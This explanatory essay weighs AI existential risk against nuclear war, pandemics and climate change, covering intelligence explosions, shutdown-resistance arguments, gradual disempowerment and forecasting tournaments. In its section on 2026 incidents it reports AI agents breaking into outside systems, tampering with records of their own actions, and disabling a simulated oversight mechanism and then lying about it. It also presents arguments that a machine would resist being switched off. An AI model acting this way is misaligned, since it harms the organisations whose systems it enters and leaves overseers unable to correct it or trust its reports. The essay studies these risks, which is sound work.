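AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous capability is five years away, and the defence takes two years to design and two more to manufacture and distribute, so it is ready a year early. If AI makes all the digital work ten times as fast, the capability arrives in six months. The design takes about ten weeks, but manufacture and distribution still take two years, so the defence comes about 20 months too late.

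Chan and colleagues expect a smaller gap in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attack and repair, though organisations' slow procedures could still delay defenders.

People could lose oversight of AI research by no longer doing it themselves. Researchers who don't run the experiments have fewer chances to notice a fault, and may eventually lose the skill to fix one. They could use AI to check AI, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A faulty system could also pass its faults on to the successor it designs.

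Speed increases the danger even if no single generation gets riskier. Suppose each generation has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody catches. By the 35th generation, the chance that at least one has done so passes 50 per cent. Reaching that point takes more than 17 years at two generations a year but only about 16 months at one every two weeks, which leaves people much less time to get better at catching flaws.

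Checks on power could fail even if AI does exactly what its owners want. If one country's AI is three months ahead of another's and progress becomes ten times as fast, that lead equals two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A rival that sees this coming might threaten or attack first. Within a country, leaders who automate the work of the state need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

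Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, if many countries and companies have advanced AI, none can easily dominate the rest, but more people can misuse it. Chan and colleagues admit that all these effects are uncertain. AI may surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would leave more time to respond. AI could also speed up safety research.

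The first and third routes require only fast progress and people who would exploit it. Loss of control needs a further argument for why a machine would act against the people who run it.

### Why a machine might resist correction

According to the usual argument, a machine could be dangerous without hating people or feeling anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while it is switched off. If it plans well enough to take this into account, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. It also has reasons to acquire more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal, since a robot with a different goal would win fewer games. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently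 advanced system unless something explicitly counteracted them.

Bostrom turned this into two general claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If both are right, a highly intelligent machine could have bad goals, and even one with a harmless goal could behave harmfully.

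Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks this view confuses intelligence with evolved instincts. People want to survive because their ancestors did, and they seek dominance because they belong to a social species. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating others. Machines didn't evolve, so in LeCun's view they will have no drive for self-preservation unless someone builds it in.

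This is a good answer to the fear that machines will be ambitious in the way people are, but the chess robot's reason to stay switched on comes from its task. Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that designers would put safeguards into the machine's objective, and would have to be very foolish not to.

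Suppose a machine's objective gives a value V to finishing a task, and there is a probability p that someone will switch the machine off first. If resistance always works, the machine benefits from resisting whenever p × V is greater than c, the total downside of resisting, including any penalty the designers have added. A modest penalty is enough for fetching one cup of coffee, which has a small V, but an open-ended goal, such as winning as many games as possible, can have an enormous V. LeCun is right that a large enough penalty removes the motive. But the penalty has to cover ways of resisting that the designers haven't thought of, and developers can't write it directly into a model whose behaviour comes from training.

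Russell's preferred solution is a machine that is uncertain what people want. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 2. Letting the owner stop a bad plan has an expected value of 6, so the machine has a reason to leave the off switch alone. This reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, and it gets weaker if the owner often makes mistakes.

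In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude that staying in operation can be useful to a machine that has no hostility to anyone, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI will resist people. Whether a particular system resists people depends on its design and training, and researchers can test for it.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by Bengio, lists three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems must have the necessary abilities, tend to use them against people's intentions, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. In February it found early signs of these abilities, but not at a dangerous level. In one laboratory study, for example, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But the researchers had told them to achieve their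 goal "at all costs", so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They rated both loss of control and self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory. The most realistic test of whether an AI system can escape is to let it try, so researchers may never be able to responsibly gather strong real-world evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

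Some evidence later came by accident from outside the laboratory. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

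Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called their surroundings a simulation. On closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers re-ran parts of it with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

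These models showed no sign of trying to preserve themselves. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In some cases, the models tried to abandon the task. The incidents support Omohundro's point that a machine can do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, but they are not evidence that AI resists correction, because nobody intervened during the runs.

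An incident at OpenAI was more worrying in this respect. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with each other, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Not every incident resulted from a configuration error. In a separate test reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

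None of these systems came close to escaping human control permanently. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which is a long time for unsupervised work but far short of surviving for months while people try to shut the system down. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control.

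The incidents' implications for far stronger systems are less clear. Misbehaviour did not simply increase with ability. When Anthropic simulated similar tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models, one of them the most capable in the comparison. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct these particular faults. The simulations were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the newer models caused severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

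The mistakes people made are probably more relevant to a runaway. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, and one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the worst incident. The company had also trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that teach models to respect limits, because it doubted their quality and staff found the model much more usable without them. Anthropic now considers this a mistake, and its later experiments suggest that more of this training would have made the model safer. During a runaway, companies would have to make such decisions far more often and have less time to discover their mistakes. Anthropic says that making extremely powerful models reliably safe is still an unsolved problem.

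### Why some people would welcome it

Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so he sees no separate group of machines to lose control to. *The Singularity Is Near* does have a long chapter on the technology's dangers, including engineered viruses. But he thinks that giving up the technology would mean giving up its cures too, and that the best defences will come from the same research.

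In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec regarded intelligent robots as humanity's descendants and expected them to take over people's work and eventually their place in the world, as children succeed their parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no central authority that could prevent it, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power.

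Sutton wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, who signed the warning by Chan and colleagues. The two also shared the 2024 Turing Award. Ignorance of how the technology works is unlikely to explain why either of them is concerned or unconcerned.

Moravec and Sutton mostly agree on the facts with people who fear a runaway, since they also expect machines to surpass people and take control, but they disagree about values. Many who fear a runaway consider the end of human control a disaster in itself, while Sutton sees it as the next stage in the development of intelligence, and no experiment could settle that disagreement. Kurzweil disagrees mainly about facts. He wants people to survive and flourish and thinks merging with machines will achieve this, so evidence that the machines would remain separate and indifferent to people should worry him.

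Sutton's optimism also assumes that the successors will be worth having. If Bostrom is right that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, the machines that take over might pursue something pointless. They also might not be conscious. Anyone who wants worthy successors therefore has a strong reason to want control over which machines people build. Even if the successors were admirable, the people alive at the time could suffer badly during the change, and most would never have agreed to it.

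### How far the effects could reach

People may also disagree because they imagine different outcomes. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event that tried to agree on when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group's conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members had different scenarios in mind. If self-improvement really takes off and doesn't fizzle out, he distinguishes three levels of outcome:

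1. AI becomes a far stronger version of what exists today. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems with ease, but it affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist.
2. AI acts in the physical world more directly, for example by running robot factories and building new ones, but people can still follow its reasoning.
3. AI understands the world in ways that people can't grasp. Asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

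Better cybersecurity would help a lot at the first level but little at the third. At the third level, human oversight would fail even if the AI were trying to help, because people couldn't understand the choices well enough to give useful feedback. This level would be impossible if the human mind could eventually understand anything, as some people think. Conitzer is less sure, and doesn't know how anyone would show which level to expect. He thinks relying on AI to do the safety research would be a "Hail Mary", because people would still have to get that AI right themselves.

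In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that even AI capable of building its own successors would not immediately change industry, society or markets. More intelligence can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades until those decades have passed, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. These bottlenecks would limit how quickly most people experience the change. Conitzer notes that this scenario is certainly not his third level and perhaps not even his second.

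Favaro and Clark are probably right that bottlenecks will slow many of the benefits, just as slow experiments limit the speed of science. But the bottlenecks also slow society's response. If an election can't be held early, voters can't remove a government that is misusing AI until the usual date. Slow institutions protect well against harm that requires their cooperation, such as the approval of an unsafe drug, but much less well against a cyberattack or an epidemic, neither of which requires anyone's approval.

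### Grave harm without a runaway

AI might do grave harm without improving explosively. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described a process they called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may care less about its citizens, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

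Competition could keep people handing decisions to AI even if nobody wanted to lose control. A company that waits for human managers to make every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately, and governments and armies face similar pressure. Each step could be sensible on its own, and no AI system would have to disobey anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts people passively giving up control as a form of loss of control, as well as AI actively undermining it.

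Handing work to machines is not in itself a catastrophe because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may keep the right to make the final decisions and the means to replace the systems. They would count the outcome as existential only if people lost their influence over the future and had no realistic way to get it back. That could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous. A slow process gives voters, courts and legislatures many chances to reverse it, but it may never produce an incident alarming enough to make them act. The argument rests mostly on reasoning about institutions, so there is less direct evidence for it than for the reckless behaviour seen in 2026.

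If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, the case for concern about AI depends less on the singularity, though a runaway would still make disempowerment harder to reverse. A legislature that has delegated too much to AI could reverse its decision if it had twenty years, but might not if it had only one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if AI progresses steadily and 20 per cent if there is a runaway, and that the chance of a runaway is 30 per cent. The total risk is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20, or 9.5 per cent. If a runaway were ruled out, the risk would fall to 5 per cent, which is still more than half the original figure.

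## How the risk compares with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a warning by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) compared nuclear weapons with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds machines molecule by molecule. He thought the new technologies were more dangerous because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

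Joy also noted that a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information, while he expected knowledge alone to be enough to misuse the new technologies. Governments had built the bomb in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit and, he thought, would not want to stop. He still wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. These take enormous effort to create, but terrorists or rogue states could then easily copy them.

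Joy was right that AI is easy to copy, since anyone who has the file of a trained model can duplicate it. He was mostly wrong about materials, because training a leading model takes so many specialised chips that its developers are easier to watch than he feared. He also considered runaway copying inside computers a nuisance that could at worst take down a network, and worried instead about machines that multiply in the physical world. However, Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion in which programs multiply.

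Within weeks, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). In the 1950s, enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists predicted an apocalypse. Both overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. Brown and Duguid thought warnings like Joy's could help prevent the outcomes they predicted, because society could act on them. In the longer *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that self-replication is a profound challenge, but still thought Joy had left society out of his account.

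Brown and Duguid's nuclear example is less reassuring than it looks. Public pressure slowed the building of power plants, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986. Protest works better against a product that customers and neighbours can refuse than against one that governments think they need to keep up with a rival, and AI is both. Brown and Duguid also called worries about robots premature because, they said, computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, but language models have since made that argument out of date.

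### Two sets of estimates

Joy quoted other people's estimates rather than giving his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Comparing AI with other dangers requires estimates that apply the same definition to each.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change over the hundred years after publication. He counts extinction, a permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation can't recover as existential catastrophes. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through the figures with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

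The other set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it reduced the population below 5,000.

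| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Experts: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | – | 0.8% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – | – | – |
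| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | – | – | – | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – | 0.05% | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The tournament figures are medians. Those for superforecasters and for AI experts come from an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, which has no entry for climate change. The institute asked about engineered pandemics only in a separate survey afterwards, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The overall figures for experts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and a reader's comment beneath it supplies the nuclear experts' 0.55 per cent. Their 8 per cent is from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

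Ord rates AI as 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction or its equivalent, and both groups in the tournament rate it about 5 times as likely. Estimates for AI also vary much more than those for nuclear war. The AI estimates that Hadshar collected run from James Fodor's 0.0005 per cent to Ord's 10 per cent, a factor of 20,000, while the highest of the three nuclear estimates is about seven times the lowest. Part of the gap over AI comes from differing definitions, because Ord, unlike the tournament, counts outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

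All of these figures cover harm from AI however fast it improves, so they can't show how dangerous an intelligence explosion would be in itself.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord reviewed his estimates but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed enough to alter the rounded figure. He did think the risk from climate change had fallen, because most of the existential risk had been in the extreme cases, which now seemed less likely. Emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that scientists had considered, and the United Nations' climate panel now put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4°C, a narrower range than its earlier 1.5–4.5°C.

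He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation had withdrawn that had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace. He did not think AI risk had clearly risen or fallen. Companies had begun to race, but governments were paying attention, and the new language models encoded a great deal of information about human values and were not inherently agents. That last point is less reassuring now that companies run language models as agents.

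Even for nuclear war, forecasts are less stable than the small spread in the table suggests. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 another group of superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people before 2045, while experts in the same exercise said 5 per cent. The later superforecasters thus gave a lower probability to a far smaller disaster, although Ord thought the danger had grown in between.

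### How people arrive at the numbers

Astronomers know of four asteroids near the Earth that are more than 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and they think they have found all of that size. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of one hitting the Earth in an average century is about one in 1.5 million. For the next century the chance is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers have worked out the orbits of the known ones and none leads to a collision. It is less certain whether people would survive an impact.

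*Homo sapiens* has survived natural risks of every kind for about 2,000 centuries. If those risks had together carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million, so the true risk must be much lower. This argument doesn't work for dangers that people created recently.

There has been no nuclear war in the roughly eighty years since 1945. If the risk of one were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without one would be 92 per cent, and at 1 per cent a year it would still be 45 per cent. The record therefore can't rule out either rate, yet the chance of a nuclear war by 2100 is about 7 per cent at the lower rate and 52 per cent at the higher. Forecasters also have to estimate how likely such a war would be to kill a tenth of humanity, and they disagree about how much sunlight the smoke from burning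 cities would block.

Nuclear near misses are also evidence, but they are hard to interpret. According to one US airman, two men had orders during a false alarm in 1962 to run through a tunnel to another launch site and shoot its lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort his launch. This could be a sign that war almost began by accident or that the safeguards worked.

For AI there is neither a count nor a relevant record. Ord got his 10 per cent by multiplying his estimate of a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century by a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of their future. Someone impressed by recent progress might raise the first number to 90 per cent and get 18 per cent overall. If they also thought people were very likely to stay in charge, they might lower the second number to 1 per cent and get 0.9 per cent. Notre Dame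 Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*, a review of Ord's book, makes a similar point about all his estimates together, suggesting that a more sceptical approach to unprecedented events could reduce the total from one in six to one in 1,000.

Scientists can sometimes calculate the risk of an unprecedented event. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Joy recounts that a revised calculation reduced the chance to three in a million, and that Edward Teller, who had raised the alarm, later dismissed the possibility entirely. The physicists could make this calculation because they understood how nuclei react. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a machine far more intelligent than people would do, so an estimate of AI risk is mostly a summary of someone's arguments. This justifies giving the estimate less weight in a ranking,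 but not treating the risk as zero.

### A tenth of humanity or all of it

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13 per cent), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38 per cent against 0.074 per cent). They seem to have thought an AI catastrophe much more likely to end in extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates gives a chance of about one in six for AI, compared with one in 54 for nuclear weapons.

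A nuclear war ends when leaders stop firing or the missiles run out, and it leaves survivors in places nobody had a reason to attack. Ord knows of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could kill everyone, though he expects the arsenals to grow. An AI system with the goal of killing everyone could keep looking for survivors. Some forecasters doubted that it would, since millions of people live in very remote places and killing them would take a lot of resources and achieve little.

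The reversal doesn't appear among the experts, who put AI first for both outcomes. It also doesn't settle which danger deserves more concern, because the probability-weighted death toll depends on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction would kill. Using the superforecasters' figures and a world population of 8 billion, that toll is 44 million for AI and 37 million for nuclear war if every such catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity. If each kills a fifth, the tolls are 58 million for AI and 69 million for nuclear war.

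On these numbers, the two dangers are about equally bad for people alive today, and which is worse depends on a guess about the size of a typical catastrophe. AI is much worse only if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence would be a loss.

### What later scoring showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability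 of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

The superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in one climate technology, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

The scores don't suggest that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did badly.

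The mistakes about AI weaken one reason for low estimates, the belief that very capable AI is a long way off. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 per cent. It rose to 1 per cent when Hadshar and the institute asked them to assume that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent under the same assumption. The gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement is about what would happen after such AI arrived.

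### Why the two sides did not converge

The tournament's designers hoped that arguments would bring participants' views closer. Participants worked in teams for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds, partly for practical reasons. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled hasty notes from mostly anonymous teammates and feedback that took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters.

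About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many of the movement's members consider existential risk a priority, so this involvement probably raised the experts' estimates. But the superforecasters are also a small social group and may share assumptions.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when their forecasts won't be tested for decades. The paper reports that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is evidence of bias among the worried, but sceptics' forecasts won't be tested before 2100 either, so they face the same temptation.

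The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller experiment in spring 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the two sides worked together to find questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Again, neither side moved much. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found about events before 2030 would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point.

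Sceptics and the worried group seem to disagree because they start from different assumptions. Sceptics think that the world rarely changes drastically and want strong evidence before they expect it to. The worried group thinks that making something more intelligent than people is dangerous unless someone shows otherwise. Ignorance of the other side's arguments isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Nor are different expectations about the next few years, since the most and least worried people in the original tournament largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators.

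The sceptics and the worried group are much closer over longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years. In the 2023 study, the median estimate of the chance of severe harm from AI over that period was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the worried group. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which an intelligence explosion would change. A sceptic who expects centuries of gradual adjustment has more reason to worry if those centuries could shrink to years.

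The two groups in the tournament also disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When Hadshar and the institute asked how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when they imagined having 50 billion dollars to spend in a world with no existing efforts to reduce the risks. They may have thought that an AI catastrophe was less likely than a nuclear one but that too few people were working to prevent it.

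### Warning, recovery, adaptation and restraint

Probabilities leave out much of what makes a danger hard to manage, including how much warning people get. Astronomers could see a large asteroid coming decades ahead, though according to Ord, none of the proposed methods could deflect one big enough to threaten extinction. Climate change also takes decades. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to arrive, although the political crisis behind it may last weeks, and a new virus can spread for weeks before anyone notices. A runaway in AI research would probably take months or years, but much of it could happen inside companies, where outsiders wouldn't see it.

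Ord's total of one in six assumes that people will act on warnings. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about one in three if people went on largely ignoring the risks, but he expected near misses to prompt them to act. Covid soon tested that assumption. By 2024 he had concluded that unity against a common threat lasts only a few months, and he was disappointed by spending on defences against future pandemics in Britain and even more in the United States. A frightening AI incident may likewise produce less action than people hope.

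Whether a society recovers from a catastrophe depends on what remains afterwards. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and Europe recovered. European diseases may have killed as many as 90 per cent of the people in the Americas, and the survivors also faced invaders, who kept the land. Most nuclear wars and pandemics would resemble the first case, because the survivors would still govern themselves. A lasting loss of control to AI would resemble the second, even if far fewer people died. Climate change differs from both, because the warming would last for centuries but people could keep adjusting to it.

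The dangers also differ in whether they adapt to defences. An asteroid does not. A natural virus evolves, but evolution favours killing the host only where that helps the virus spread. People who design a weapon can study the defences and look for a way round them, which is a main reason Ord thinks engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than natural ones. A capable AI system with a harmful goal could do the same, perhaps faster than the defenders could respond. However, it is much less certain that any AI system will have such a goal than that a hostile army does.

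Holding back AI would mean giving up unusually large benefits. Watching for asteroids takes little more than telescopes, and a country that gives up biological weapons loses no medicines. Cutting emissions requires more sacrifice, but other sources of energy can replace coal and oil. A halt to AI would delay medical cures that have no obvious substitute. Joy wrote that nuclear technology divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, and that radioactivity made cheating easier to detect, but that the newer technologies had no such clear division. Inspectors can find a data centre, but they cannot easily tell from the outside whether its chips are being used to design a drug or a better AI system.

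### AI as a cause of other disasters

AI can change the risks from nuclear war and pandemics as well as being a separate entry in a table of risks. The tournament's forecasters listed biological and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people. AI already makes a large difference to ordinary biology research. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million.

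Few people want to start a deadly pandemic, but Ord worries that as AI gives more people the ability, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast that AI could raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 3 to 14 per cent. Most such epidemics would kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

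AI might raise the risk of nuclear war mainly through politics. Ord thinks the possibility of war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to existential risk this century, ten times his figure for nuclear war, because such a war makes other disasters more likely. AI could lead to such a war if, as Chan and colleagues worry, a country attacked before a rival's AI got too far ahead. AI affects climate change more slowly and could make it worse or better. Data centres use a lot of electricity, but AI might also help engineers make clean energy cheaper.

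It can be unclear which row of Ord's table a disaster belongs in. If a terrorist makes a virus with the help of an obedient AI system, the AI has done what its user wanted, so the deaths would seem to belong under engineered pandemics rather than "unaligned" AI. Suppose the chance of such a pandemic this century is 1 per cent without AI's help and 3 per cent with it, and that there is an 80 per cent chance AI becomes good enough to help. The total risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, or 2.6 per cent. AI adds 1.6 points of that, but the table would show all of it as pandemic risk.

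The same reasoning favours AI when it helps to prevent disasters. Companies had several Covid vaccines ready within a year, although experts had expected development to take at least two years, and AI could shorten the design stage further. If AI halved the 2.6 per cent pandemic risk by improving vaccines and detection, the pandemic row would fall to 1.3 per cent, but the AI row would not reflect the benefit.

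Some precautions are worth taking whichever row of the table is right. Ord recommends cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, and tests that read all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a virus nobody has seen before. These would work against a natural virus or one designed by a person or an AI system, and would also reduce colds and flu.

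## Whether to act now or put nearer harms first

Much of the work on a runaway is harder to recommend than cleaner indoor air, which would help even if no disaster came. A researcher who spends a year on it can't spend that year fixing software that unfairly rejects job applicants. Someone who accepts that a runaway is possible may still think the software should come first. The best-known comparison for this view comes from Andrew Ng, who sat on the 2009 AAAI panel. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), he reportedly said in 2015 that worrying about existential risk from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

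In Ng's comparison, Mars might one day be crowded, but nobody lives there yet, so nobody knows what the crowding would look like or which of today's plans would help. The 2009 panel similarly suggested turning attention to nearer problems.

### The case for nearer harms

Present harms have victims who can describe what happened to them. People already use AI to make fake pornography of real women, and automated decisions can repeat the prejudices in the data they are based on. Researchers can measure how often a system wrongly rejects one group of applicants, change it and measure again, but they can't test a safeguard this way against a machine that doesn't exist. If two problems were equally serious, this would be a good reason to start with the present one.

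Critics also think that concern about distant dangers draws attention away from nearer ones. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told *Scientific American* that vague talk of extinction was "a smokescreen" for more urgent issues. Other critics in the same article named discrimination, privacy and labour rights. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

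In its July 2025 commentary, Brookings argued that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, especially as funding tightened. One reason it gave was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research even at a technician's level. Thirteen months later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. Brookings also said that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence, so its own reasoning now supports starting on them earlier.

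### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a case that is harder to refute by pointing to better models. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as a separate species and expect it to change society over decades, because people and organisations have to change their habits before they can benefit from it. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work.

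Narayanan's more recent example is the low use of ChatGPT's reasoning models. Before August 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and 7 per cent of paying users chose one on a given day, although these were the most capable models available. He told the publisher O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would not be "an exception to these patterns".

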